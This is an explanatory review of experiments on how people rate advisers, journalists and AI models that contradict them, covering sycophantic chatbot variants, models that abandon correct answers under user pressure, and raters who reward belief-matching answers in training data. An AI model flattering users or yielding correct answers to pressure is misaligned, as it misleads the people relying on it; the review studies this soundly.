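Some people reject an adviser even when they know exactly how much better the adviser did. In *Ignoring Good Advice*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) asked 1,503 online workers to guess ten coin tosses and solve ten puzzles from a visual IQ test. The workers then saw their own scores and those of two earlier participants, one who had guessed 7 tosses correctly and one who had solved 9 puzzles. For each task, they could submit the earlier participant's answers instead of their own, and the researchers explained how this would change their chance of winning a bonus.

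People kept their own answers in about 25% of the 2,757 decisions in which the other person's were better. They took worse answers in only 2 of 73 cases, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the refusals.

Ronayne and Sgroi also report that people refused more often when the other person had won through skill, but the evidence for this is thin. Overall, people refused more often in the coin task (28%) than in the puzzle task (21%). The effect of skill appears only among 143 people who stood to gain equally from switching in both tasks. Of these, 12 refused only the puzzle answers, none refused only the coin answers, and 16 refused both. People may find it easier to admit that someone was luckier than that someone was better at puzzles. That would fit with self-protection, but not with the genius effect, in which people exaggerate a rival's ability.

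Ronayne and Sgroi doubt that people were protecting their self-image, because the participants had just seen their exact scores and could hardly deceive themselves. They emphasize the sunk cost fallacy more, here a reluctance to abandon answers one has worked for. They predicted that the people least prone to this fallacy would accept better answers more often than those most prone to it, by 21 percentage points in the coin task and 16 in the puzzle task. Resentment of the other person's pay may also have contributed. When participants learned that the other person had received $100 rather than 50 cents, they accepted better answers about 5.5 percentage points less often.

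None of these people had experienced a contradiction, because they saw the other person's score but not the answers. They also had very little money at stake. The researchers drew only ten participants for a possible 50-cent bonus, so switching to answers that scored three points higher was worth at most about a tenth of a cent. Some people may not have thought switching was worth the trouble. Ronayne and Sgroi point out that people switched more often when the other person's lead was larger, which suggests they paid some attention to the benefit.

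People can also undervalue disagreement because they don't see how to use it. *Would You Use a South-Pointing Compass?*, a conference poster by Naborn, André and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 278 people predicted the winner of a baseball game for a bonus. They could consult a model that was right 50% of the time or one that was right 30% of the time. 78% of participants chose the 50% model, which is no better than a coin toss, although betting against the 30% model wins 70% of the time. In another experiment with 203 people, participants deciding whom to ask about a new ballot measure preferred someone who weakly agreed with their politics to someone who strongly disagreed, although the strong disagreement was more informative.

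Naborn and colleagues doubt that dislike of disagreeable people is the main cause, since the baseball models had almost no social side. They suspect that people look for information that fits the question they have in mind. Someone wondering which film they will like, for example, thinks of a friend with similar tastes. When the researchers asked people to imagine rejecting a film instead, the preference for the agreeing adviser weakened. The baseball model was usually wrong, so choosing against it isn't a penalty for being right. But the result offers a reason other than dislike why people might pass over a useful critic.

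### Disliking the messenger and distrusting the correction

Studies of liking and trust give a less favourable picture. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments in which people disliked those who brought them bad news, even when the messenger was not responsible for it. In the first, as described in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019), a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, and a colleague read out the result. Participants who lost rated this colleague as less likeable than winners did. In another experiment, people imagined learning the result of a skin biopsy. Bad news lowered their liking for the nurse who delivered it, but not for a second nurse who was there to book the next appointment.

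In one of the experiments, participants could win 50 cents by predicting whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. When a research assistant told participants they had guessed wrong, they liked her less and believed she had been hoping they would fail. This is somewhat like learning that an AI was right and you were wrong, except that the assistant had made no prediction herself. John and colleagues also found that the dislike of messengers was distinct from a reaction to information people disagreed with, and that it shrank when people knew the messenger meant well.

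The timing is different in the used-car example too. The AI gives its warning while the buyer can still decide not to buy the car, and a mechanic later tells the buyer that the gearbox has failed. Dislike of the messenger might therefore lower the AI's score on the day of the warning, but some of the buyer's irritation after the failure may be directed at the mechanic.

Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn describe their studies of a similar reaction to journalists in *Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (Nieman Lab, 2024). Participants read a real fact-check that either confirmed or corrected a political or economic claim. About 10% expressed strong distrust of journalists who confirmed a claim, compared with about 22% for journalists who corrected one. A second study found the same pattern with marketing claims, such as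 whether a cooking trick saved time.

In Dolan (2024), *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation*, participants first rated how likely each claim was to be true. The extra distrust appeared even when readers already suspected the claim was false, so it can't simply be a reaction to having their own view contradicted. It also appeared when the correction changed readers' minds. People can evidently accept a correction and still think less of the person who made it. Someone who reacted this way to an AI might follow its advice but rate it poorly.

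Still, neither set of studies tests for an outright penalty. Each compares a true but unwelcome statement with a true and welcome one, like comparing the correct warning about a faulty car (*c*) with correct approval of a sound one (*a*). No messenger announced a win that turned out to be false, and no journalist confirmed a claim that readers later learned was false. Stein and Meyersohn's readers also knew what was true only from the journalist.

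### Contradiction by a robot with no reputation

*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) reports an experiment that found no reaction to contradiction. In it, 307 people in Toulouse guessed the colour of a ball from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. They received advice from a cartoon robot that was equally likely to be always right or right half the time. Advice about the first ball was free. Participants could then buy the same robot's advice about a second ball for 5 points, when a correct guess earned 500. They learned the colours only after both guesses.

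A robot that said "blue" contradicted what the jar suggested, and participants had a good reason to think less of it. With seven green balls, a perfect robot says "blue" 30% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a robot that said "blue" is perfect is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.38$$

compared with 0.58 for a robot that said "green". After hearing "blue", participants should have stopped buying. Instead, they bought advice about equally often whichever colour the robot had named, and about half of those asked did not change their opinion of its quality at all.

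Participants therefore did not penalize the robot for contradicting them, even where they should have. But this is weak evidence about wounded pride, since participants expected green only because they knew how many green balls there were. Bregolin and colleagues cite a trial by Schoar and Sun (2024) that involved real opinions about investing, in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it matched what they already believed.

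### Why the results differ

The table compares the main studies on the features most likely to explain their different results.

| Study | What people did | How they learned the truth | Could they see that someone had wrongly agreed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaquiery and Yeung, dates with feedback | Chose an adviser | Saw the correct year | Yes | Strong preference for accuracy |
| Pescetelli and Yeung, dots with feedback | Rated and used advice | Heard a tone after errors | Yes | Accuracy mattered more, but agreement also helped |
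| Ronayne and Sgroi | Kept or swapped answers | Saw total scores | No | Refused better answers 25% of the time |
| John and colleagues | Rated likeability | Heard it from the messenger | No | Disliked bearers of bad news |
| Stein and Meyersohn | Rated distrust | Read it in the fact-check | No | Distrusted corrections more |
| Bregolin and colleagues | Bought more advice | Only after buying | No | Contradiction made no difference |

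The type of measure explains some of the conflict between these findings. Accuracy matters most when people choose a source of help, and least when they rate how much they like or trust someone. But the type of measure can't explain all of the conflict, since Pescetelli and Yeung found that advisers who agreed with people had an advantage in both ratings and influence, and Ronayne and Sgroi found that some people refused advice even in a simple choice.

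A more important difference between the studies is whether people could see that an adviser had wrongly agreed with them. Accuracy clearly counted for more than agreement only in the two studies where they could. People may rate an adviser who correctly disagreed with them below one who correctly agreed, but above one who wrongly agreed. None of these studies found an outright penalty for correct disagreement once people knew who had been right.

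Money doesn't seem to explain much of the difference between these results. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants strongly preferred the accurate adviser even though they earned only points, which had no effect on their pay. In Toulouse, participants could earn €5 for a correct guess, and contradiction made no difference. Naborn and colleagues found that people undervalued disagreement whether or not money was at stake.

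How much people care about the subject could matter more, but the evidence is patchy. The clearest preference for accuracy comes from a quiz about historical dates, but according to Jaquiery's thesis, these experiments deliberately removed most of the social and personal motives that might lead people to seek agreement. People refused equally valuable help more often on an IQ test than on coin tosses, which would fit with pride playing a role. But Stein and Meyersohn found extra distrust of corrections about cooking tricks, where few readers can have had much pride at stake. None of these experiments varied how much people cared about their original answer and then showed them that the adviser who contradicted it had been right.

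## How people rate AI that disagrees with them before the truth is known

In experiments, people usually rate an AI that challenges them lower than one that supports them when they don't yet know the truth. They may do this partly out of resentment, which could last after they learn the AI was right, and partly because they believe the AI is mistaken.

### An assistant that puts accuracy first

For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain used four versions of the language model GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy first, correct users directly and change its position only for a good reason. They told the softly sycophantic version to begin with agreement and raise any concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic version never to tell users they were wrong. The default version had no extra instructions.

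The four versions all scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test. They differed much more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when a simulated user kept pressing them to change their answers.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk with one version of the AI about stricter content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards, participants rated the AI on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher each version's ratings were than the objective version's, after statistical adjustment.

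| Version | Correct on TruthfulQA after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Softly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also trusted the objective version 0.52 points less than the default. Its average ratings were still above the middle of the scale, all between 3.6 and 3.8. But a developer who chose between these versions by user satisfaction would choose the default over the one that best resisted pressure.

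These participants weren't penalizing correct answers, because the policy questions had no agreed right answer and the accuracy test was separate. They may not have been penalizing disagreement either, because the objective version was also told to be brief and leave out unnecessary praise. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not separate disagreement from tone.

The objective version may have made some people doubt their opinions. Participants became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the default, although the overall difference among the four versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. In another experiment, 198 people used the same versions to get feedback on emails. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 9 for the default, but the final emails were of similar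 quality.

### Advice that tells people they are in the wrong

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on personal conflicts with a total of 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the original poster to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum users. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed or criticized what they had done.

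Across the three experiments, people rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points out of 7 for quality and 0.61 points (13%) for willingness to use the AI again.

If the forum was right, people in the first two experiments preferred a wrong agreement to a correct contradiction. In the used-car example, this would be like rating the false reassurance above the correct warning on the day the AI gave it. But a vote by strangers on someone's manners is less conclusive than a broken gearbox, and participants might have rated the replies differently if they had known the verdict.

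Tone doesn't seem to explain most of this result. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote both supportive and critical replies in a warm, human style and in a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to rated quality or willingness to return, but a warm style did narrow the gap in moral trust, meaning belief in the AI's integrity. None of the experiments included a reply that was neither supportive nor critical, because people often took such replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap was a reward for support and how much was a penalty for criticism.

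Participants often accepted the criticism despite rating it lower. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Similarly, corrections changed the minds of fact-check readers but made them trust the journalist less. A rating can therefore understate how much a person benefited from the advice.

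Some of what people reward in an AI may have little to do with its advice. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. They reported more emotional support and recognition from the sycophantic AI, but no significant difference in practical advice or new perspectives. Among the 500 people who chose between three styles of AI, those who picked the sycophantic one tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

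The preference for sycophantic AI also lasted beyond a first conversation. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those assigned a sycophantic AI kept rating their conversations as more helpful than those assigned a neutral or challenging AI did. Participants rated each conversation as soon as it ended, so most ratings came before they had tried the advice.

### Criticism from a machine

People may have less reason to feel judged when criticism comes from software, but they don't necessarily resent it less. In an experiment in *Shame or Anger?* (2026), 265 workers in China read about an employee who had received a poor performance review from either a manager or an AI system. On five-point scales, they expected the employee to feel less shame after the AI's review (2.88 against 3.57) but slightly more anger (2.25 against 2.05). The difference in anger is only about a quarter of a standard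 deviation, and both anger averages are low on the scale.

These emotions could affect a rating in opposite ways. If people underrate critics to avoid feeling ashamed, they may have less need to do so with an AI. But anger, unlike shame, is directed at someone or something else, so an angry user might give the AI a lower score. The participants guessed the feelings of a fictional employee instead of rating the AI, and the review criticized that employee's work rather than contradicting a belief.

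The same article reports a survey of 659 employees at nine Chinese companies. Those who received more negative feedback from AI also reported more anger, with a correlation of 0.33. The link was stronger among people who disliked algorithms making decisions. The survey can't show that the AI's feedback caused the anger, since people in frustrating jobs might report more of both.

People may also rate an AI lower whatever it says. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. AI had written all the replies, but participants gave higher ratings for quality and trust when they thought a person had written them. So if a critical AI is rated lower than a critical human, the cause could be this general preference for humans rather than resentment at being corrected by a machine.

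### Why more flattery may not help

People's preference for supportive AI has limits. Neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions received significantly higher ratings than the default. The default was already agreeable, choosing answers that matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in three tests.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that making a chatbot more sycophantic could lower its ratings. Their 1,500 participants worked on tasks such as investing money, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Participants stated their leaning, and then some of them chatted with an AI. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. For a more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic version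 less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The experiment had no version less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have liked more disagreement.

A smaller study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), compared chatbots that opposed people's views, reinforced them or gave a balanced account. Participants trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less (4.56 on average) than either the reinforcing one (5.17) or the balanced one (5.49), but they still tended to praise its reasoning.

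These results suggest that people dislike open opposition more consistently than they like extra praise. The subject may also matter, since people discussing a quarrel or a difficult decision may want comfort, while someone forecasting a share price has more use for an opposing argument. This would fit the results, but none of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of task.

### What raters reward in training data

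Data sets of human preferences show what raters choose outside experiments on sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers rated by Anthropic's crowdworkers. They had the language model GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted the raters' choices with the formula that reward models use, but replaced the difference between the two answers' reward scores with a weighted sum over the features, $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. The value of $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ shows how much raters favour the feature when all the others are the same.

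Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. In a reward model, a 56% preference corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.24. The raters also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues estimated one average effect for matching a user's beliefs, whether right or wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two cases by using an AI grader to judge whether each user's claims deserved agreement and how strongly each answer supported or challenged them. They applied the grader to the same crowdworker data set and to the choices of Chatbot Arena users and recruited annotators.

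Unlike crowdworkers and Arena users, the recruited annotators had almost no overall preference for agreeable answers (a margin of 1.5 percentage points). The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the margin was 14.5 points among crowdworkers and 14.2 among Arena users.

Pairs in which only one answer had undeserved agreement show how raters treated that fault. The table also shows undeserved pushback, where an answer strongly challenged a valid claim.

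| Share of all pairs | Crowdworkers | Arena users | Recruited annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer wrongly agreed | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the rejected answer wrongly agreed | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Only the preferred answer wrongly pushed back | 5.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Only the rejected answer wrongly pushed back | 8.5% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

When only one of the two answers wrongly agreed, crowdworkers chose it 58% of the time, Arena users 55% and recruited annotators 50%, so two of the three groups slightly preferred undeserved agreement. The raters rejected undeserved pushback at least as consistently. When only one answer wrongly pushed back, they chose the other 59%, 74% and 61% of the time, respectively.

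The first of these comparisons is roughly between a correct contradiction and a wrong agreement before the outcome is known. The match is inexact because the better answer may have asked the user a question instead of contradicting them. On Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, so they may also differ in ways unrelated to agreement.

The preference for agreeable answers also varied between users. Among Arena users who had made valid claims, those who seemed closed to disagreement favoured agreeable answers by 21.8 points, compared with 13.4 for those who seemed open to it. When open users made invalid claims, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. Arena users preferred agreement more strongly when the stakes were high (16.3 points, against 7.8 for low stakes), while crowdworkers preferred it less strongly (2.9 against 12.5). This may be because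 crowdworkers have less at stake themselves.

The finding that raters slightly prefer undeserved agreement depends on the AI grader correctly identifying which claims deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority view of three human judges in 92% of 299 test cases. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried two other AI graders, each pair of graders gave the same answer about whether agreement was inappropriate only 71% to 78% of the time. Random labelling mistakes would make the raters' preference look smaller than it is, but the evidence still doesn't support the claim that raters generally reward flattery.

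### Why a lower rating can be fair

A large gap between ratings of agreement and disagreement doesn't necessarily show bias. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 people evaluated what they thought was an AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. They said whether each decision about a photograph was correct, looked at an explanation of what the AI had detected, and then rated its performance. When the AI classified a photograph as dangerous and gave a precise explanation, its average score was 90.8 out of 100 if participants agreed and 40.7 if they disagreed.

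These are the same people's ratings of different decisions. Anyone who thought the AI had missed a danger or flagged one that wasn't there had good reason to rate it lower, and the instructions allowed raters to consider correctness. Participants didn't reward agreement alone. When they agreed with the AI that a scene was dangerous but the explanation was irrelevant, the average score was only 44.3.

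The used-car example shows how a gap can arise without any bias. Suppose that raters who don't know the outcome give the average of the scores they would give in each case, weighted by how likely they think each case is. A rater who is still 80% sure that the car is sound after reading the AI's answer will use the invented scores like this:

| Rater | Score for agreement | Score for contradiction |
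|---|---|---|
| Uninvolved | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.0 |
| User | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 |

The uninvolved rater has no pride at stake but still scores agreement 3.6 points higher than disagreement. If this rater were only 50% sure about the car, both answers would get 5.5. The user's gap is 5.0 points, and only the extra 1.4 come from scoring the cases differently. To measure that extra part in a real experiment, researchers would need to know how confident people were and how an uninvolved person with the same confidence would rate the same answers. None of the studies above made this comparison.

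A rater's honest mistake can also persist after an AI explains itself. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices used a more and a less sycophantic chatbot on technical problems. One participant had a mistaken theory about why a model was performing badly. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly attributed this to overfitting (fitting the training data so closely that the model does badly on new data). The participant still didn't believe it and rated the chatbot's reliability as low. This was a low score for a correct contradiction, given by someone who didn't know it was correct. Overall, participants felt that they improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot.

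Foresight ratings also poorly predict how people will rate the AI once they know it was right. A third rater might resent correct warnings so much that, after the gearbox fails, they would give the AI's warning 2 instead of the user's 6. This is an outright penalty, because the same rater would give false reassurance 3. But if their other scores match the user's and they are also 80% sure that the car is sound, they will give the warning 2.0 on the first day, compared with the user's 2.8. The four-point difference between them shrinks to 0.8 because both think the warning is probably wrong.

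## How people rate AI after the truth shows it was right

Once people know that an AI was right, those who dislike being corrected can no longer mark it down just for seeming mistaken. Only a few experiments have asked people about an AI after they learned this. In most of them, people trusted or relied on the AI more after learning that it had been right, even when it had contradicted them, and none found an outright penalty. But these experiments mostly measured trust and reliance rather than how people rated a particular answer, and participants responded within minutes of learning the truth.

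### Rejecting advice that proves right

In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people, most of them young adults, to imagine three decisions that ended badly. In one story, they wanted a plane ticket, and an adviser recommended waiting because the price might fall. Some participants read that they had ignored the advice and paid 778 złoty before the price fell to 542. Others read that they had followed the advice and the price had risen from 542 to 778. The other two stories, about a winter jacket and a stock market investment, followed the same pattern. The adviser was an AI algorithm for about half of the participants and a human expert for the rest.

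After each story, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they would take the same adviser's advice next time. The table shows the average ratings.

| What happened | AI | Human expert | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected advice that proved right | 3.56 | 3.95 | 3.75 |
| Followed advice that proved wrong | 1.86 | 2.04 | 1.95 |

The 1.8-point gap between the two situations is very large. Participants expected to feel about the same regret in both, so any annoyance at having ignored good advice did not turn them against the adviser. However, the measure of regret was poor because it combined two questions whose answers were only weakly related.

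This looks like strong evidence against a penalty for being right, but the design leaves other explanations open. Stachowicz and Idzikowska point out that the rejected advice was always right and the followed advice was always wrong. Participants may have cared about accuracy, or they may have blamed the adviser only when following the advice cost them money. To separate these explanations, the researchers recommend an experiment that also includes correct advice that people follow and wrong advice that they reject.

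The stories also had no AI that wrongly agreed with someone. Participants had no stated opinion before the advice arrived, so those who waited for a cheaper ticket could say that the AI had misled them. A buyer who already thought the car was a good choice before the AI agreed would have made the same mistake as the AI, and might be more forgiving. The scores for a correct contradiction and a wrong agreement could therefore be closer together than 3.56 and 1.86. The mistakes were also imaginary, so nobody lost money or had a real opinion proved wrong.

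People rated the AI lower than the expert after correct advice (3.56 against 3.95) and slightly lower after wrong advice, and the two gaps did not differ significantly. The lower score for correct advice may therefore not mean that people give machines less credit for being right. A general preference for human advisers, like the one Cheng and colleagues found, would explain both gaps.

### An assistant that corrects confident mistakes

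*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people actually held mistaken views. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers then chose four answers for each student to discuss with the language model GPT-4.5: the two correct answers and the two wrong answers that the student was most sure of. Average confidence in these answers was 91%.

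GPT-4.5 argued for whichever answer the researchers had given it. For some students it was right in all four conversations, for others in two, and for the rest in none. After each conversation, students could change their answer and then saw the correct one. In a fifth conversation, about a question the students were unsure of, GPT-4.5 always disagreed with them.

The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer when it contradicted them, and how they later rated its reliability on a seven-point scale.

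| Assistant in the first four conversations | Adopted its answer, first conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% | 2.5 |

Students who repeatedly learned that the assistant was right became more willing to believe it when it contradicted them. They also liked it more than students liked the assistant that was always wrong. If people resent an AI for correcting their confident mistakes, the resentment was too weak to cancel the benefit of being right.

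The reliability score of 4.1 is only just above the middle of the scale, perhaps because of the fifth conversation. The researchers gave the assistant the wrong answer in about half of the fifth conversations. They analysed 40 with students whose assistant had been right until then, and it had the wrong answer in 24 of them. Students rated the assistant after seeing the correct answer, so many had just seen a reliable assistant make its first mistake.

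The benefit depended on students learning the truth. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but never saw the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, they adopted the assistant's answer about equally often whether it had been right every time (90%), half the time (88%) or never (89%). Its reliability ratings (4.5, 3.9 and 3.9) did not differ significantly.

In the third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to see the correct answers or not. Some students had conversations with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint. In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued against the correct answer that the student was most sure of. Among students who had seen the correct answers, 67% gave in to an assistant that had always been right before, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Among students who had not seen them, 38% and 48%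 gave in, which is not a significant difference. Seeing the correct answers also made students rate the accurate assistant as more likeable and reliable than the inaccurate one. Jaquiery and Yeung found the same pattern for advisers on historical dates, but those advisers could not argue back.

### Why a preference for accuracy can hide a penalty

The experiments by Jones and colleagues are good evidence that people value accuracy, but they don't show how people react to contradiction. Each student had been right about two of the questions and wrong about two, so every assistant agreed with the student in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two.

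| Assistant | Agreed and was right | Agreed and was wrong | Contradicted and was right | Contradicted and was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the invented scores for the four used car conversations, the uninvolved rater would give the always-right assistant an average of 8.5, and the user would give it 7.5. The resentful rater, who gives a correct contradiction 2 and a wrong agreement 3, would give it 5.5. All three would give the always-wrong assistant an average of 2.5. Even a rater who penalizes correct contradiction outright would strongly prefer the always-right assistant, because it also agreed with them when they were right.

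Keeping agreement constant made sense for studying accuracy, since students could not simply favour the assistant that agreed with them most. But students gave only one rating, at the end of the session, and it covered five conversations of different kinds. The researchers could also have studied contradiction by asking for a rating after each conversation.

Accuracy also raised ratings more in some experiments than in others. In the first, an assistant that was right in all four early conversations was rated only 0.2 points more reliable than one that was right in two. In the fourth, which used the newer model GPT-5 and adults recruited online, the difference was 1.4 points (5.4 against 4.0). Likeability rose less, from 4.9 to 5.3.

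The fourth experiment also compared AI advisers with human ones. Being right every time instead of half the time raised a human adviser's reliability rating by only 0.5 points, from 3.8 to 4.3. Participants thought that the accurate human and AI advisers had made errors about equally often, so they seem to have given the AI more credit for a similar record. This is the reverse of what Stachowicz and Idzikowska's comparison might suggest, but the human advisers were different. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, they were other participants, who often had to defend answers they didn't understand. One argued that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. Participants who read a bad explanation for a correct answer may have thought the adviser was just lucky.

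### The four cases in a memory test

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, came closer to comparing the four cases. They showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each. After a four-minute distraction task, participants saw 40 pairs and chose the picture they remembered from each. An automated aid then recommended the left or right picture, and participants could change their answer. They learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

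Trust went up when the aid was right and down when it was wrong, which is the opposite of an outright penalty. The increase was larger when the participant's first answer had been wrong. Participants had only two pictures to choose from, so in those cases a correct aid must have contradicted them. A correct contradiction therefore raised trust more than a correct agreement did.

Yang and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid by comparison with their own performance. It could also be a reasonable inference. If participants got a pair wrong, it was probably a difficult one, and a right answer to a difficult question says more about skill. Suppose that a strong aid gets 95% of easy pairs right and a weak one gets 85%, while for hard pairs the figures are 80% and 40%. Someone who starts out thinking that the aid is equally likely to be strong or weak should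 raise the chance that it is strong to 0.53 after a right answer on an easy pair:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.85} \approx 0.53$$

After a right answer on a hard pair, the chance should rise to 0.67:

$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.40} \approx 0.67$$

Hindsight bias would have the opposite effect, but participants who had just failed to recognize a picture had fresh evidence that the task was hard, which a car buyer may not have.

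There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results to the buyer. Forgetting a picture is less embarrassing than misjudging a car, and the aid gave no argument that might irritate anyone. The researchers also did not assign the cases at random, since they depended partly on what participants remembered. Trust in an aid after 40 quick recommendations is also different from a score for one piece of advice.

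The aid's wrong answers changed trust more than its right ones did. There was weaker evidence that trust fell further when the aid had contradicted a participant's correct initial answer. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports a similar reaction in a prediction task. People who saw the results came to trust an accurate AI more over time, but their trust dropped after rounds in which they relied on the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone.

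An AI that contradicts people could therefore lose trust overall even if people don't penalize it for being right. If each wrong contradiction lowers trust twice as much as a correct one raises it, the AI must be right in more than two-thirds of its contradictions to gain trust. A developer who looked only at average trust might mistake users' reaction to the AI's errors for resentment of being corrected.

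### When being right earns little

*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) found that people who reject an algorithm's advice tend to keep rejecting it. In the experiment, 88 people each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against another person for small amounts of money. In each round, they chose a move, saw an algorithm's recommendation and then made their final choice. When the algorithm contradicted their first choice, they rejected its advice half the time.

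The table shows how often players rejected contradicting advice, depending on what they had done in the previous round and how it turned out.

| Previous round | After following the advice | After rejecting the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 15.5% | 79.0% |
| Drew | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| Lost | 37.1% | 58.0% |

In this game, if a player's move loses, either of the other two moves would have won or drawn. So players who rejected the algorithm's advice and lost had always turned down a better move, yet they rejected its advice again 58% of the time (bottom right figure).

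This is partly because some players distrusted the algorithm throughout. Gill and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model that compares each player's choices across rounds. The baseline was the odds of rejecting advice after a round in which the player followed it and drew. After players rejected contradicting advice and lost, their odds of rejecting advice in the next round were about 1.6 times the baseline if the advice would have drawn, and roughly equal to the baseline if it would have won. After they rejected advice and won, the odds were about 2.5 times the baseline.

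Players gave the algorithm some credit for correctly contradicting them. They were less likely to reject it afterwards than after other rounds in which they had ignored it, which does not suggest an outright penalty. But their rejection rate returned to the baseline only when they learned they had missed a win, not a draw. Gill and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as self-serving, with players stricter towards the algorithm than towards themselves.

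Another explanation is that one round is weak evidence of the advice's quality. The algorithm's help raised the chance of winning a round only from 30.8% to 35.2%, so it was not unreasonable for a player to ignore one missed win. Over longer periods, players did notice good advice. The more often the algorithm gave winning advice in the first five rounds, the less often they rejected it afterwards. When the opponent was a copy of the algorithm, players rejected advice more often overall, and losing after following it no longer made them more likely to reject it.

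People can also fail to credit an AI for correcting someone else. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play a student choosing courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the student picked an invalid course, the adviser missed it and an AI caught it. In others, there was no mistake. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

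The mistake lowered trust in the adviser, but catching it did not significantly raise trust in the AI. When the adviser had asked the AI to check the timetable, for example, participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 67 out of 100 if the AI found a problem and 83 if it did not.

This could mean that people give an AI no credit for being right when a human serves them directly. The evidence is limited because only 109 participants had an AI to rate, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain. The AI also never made a mistake in any version, such as approving an invalid timetable, so participants could not compare its success with a failure. The student had picked the wrong course, but participants were following a script, so the AI did not contradict an opinion of their own.

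### The experiment that is missing

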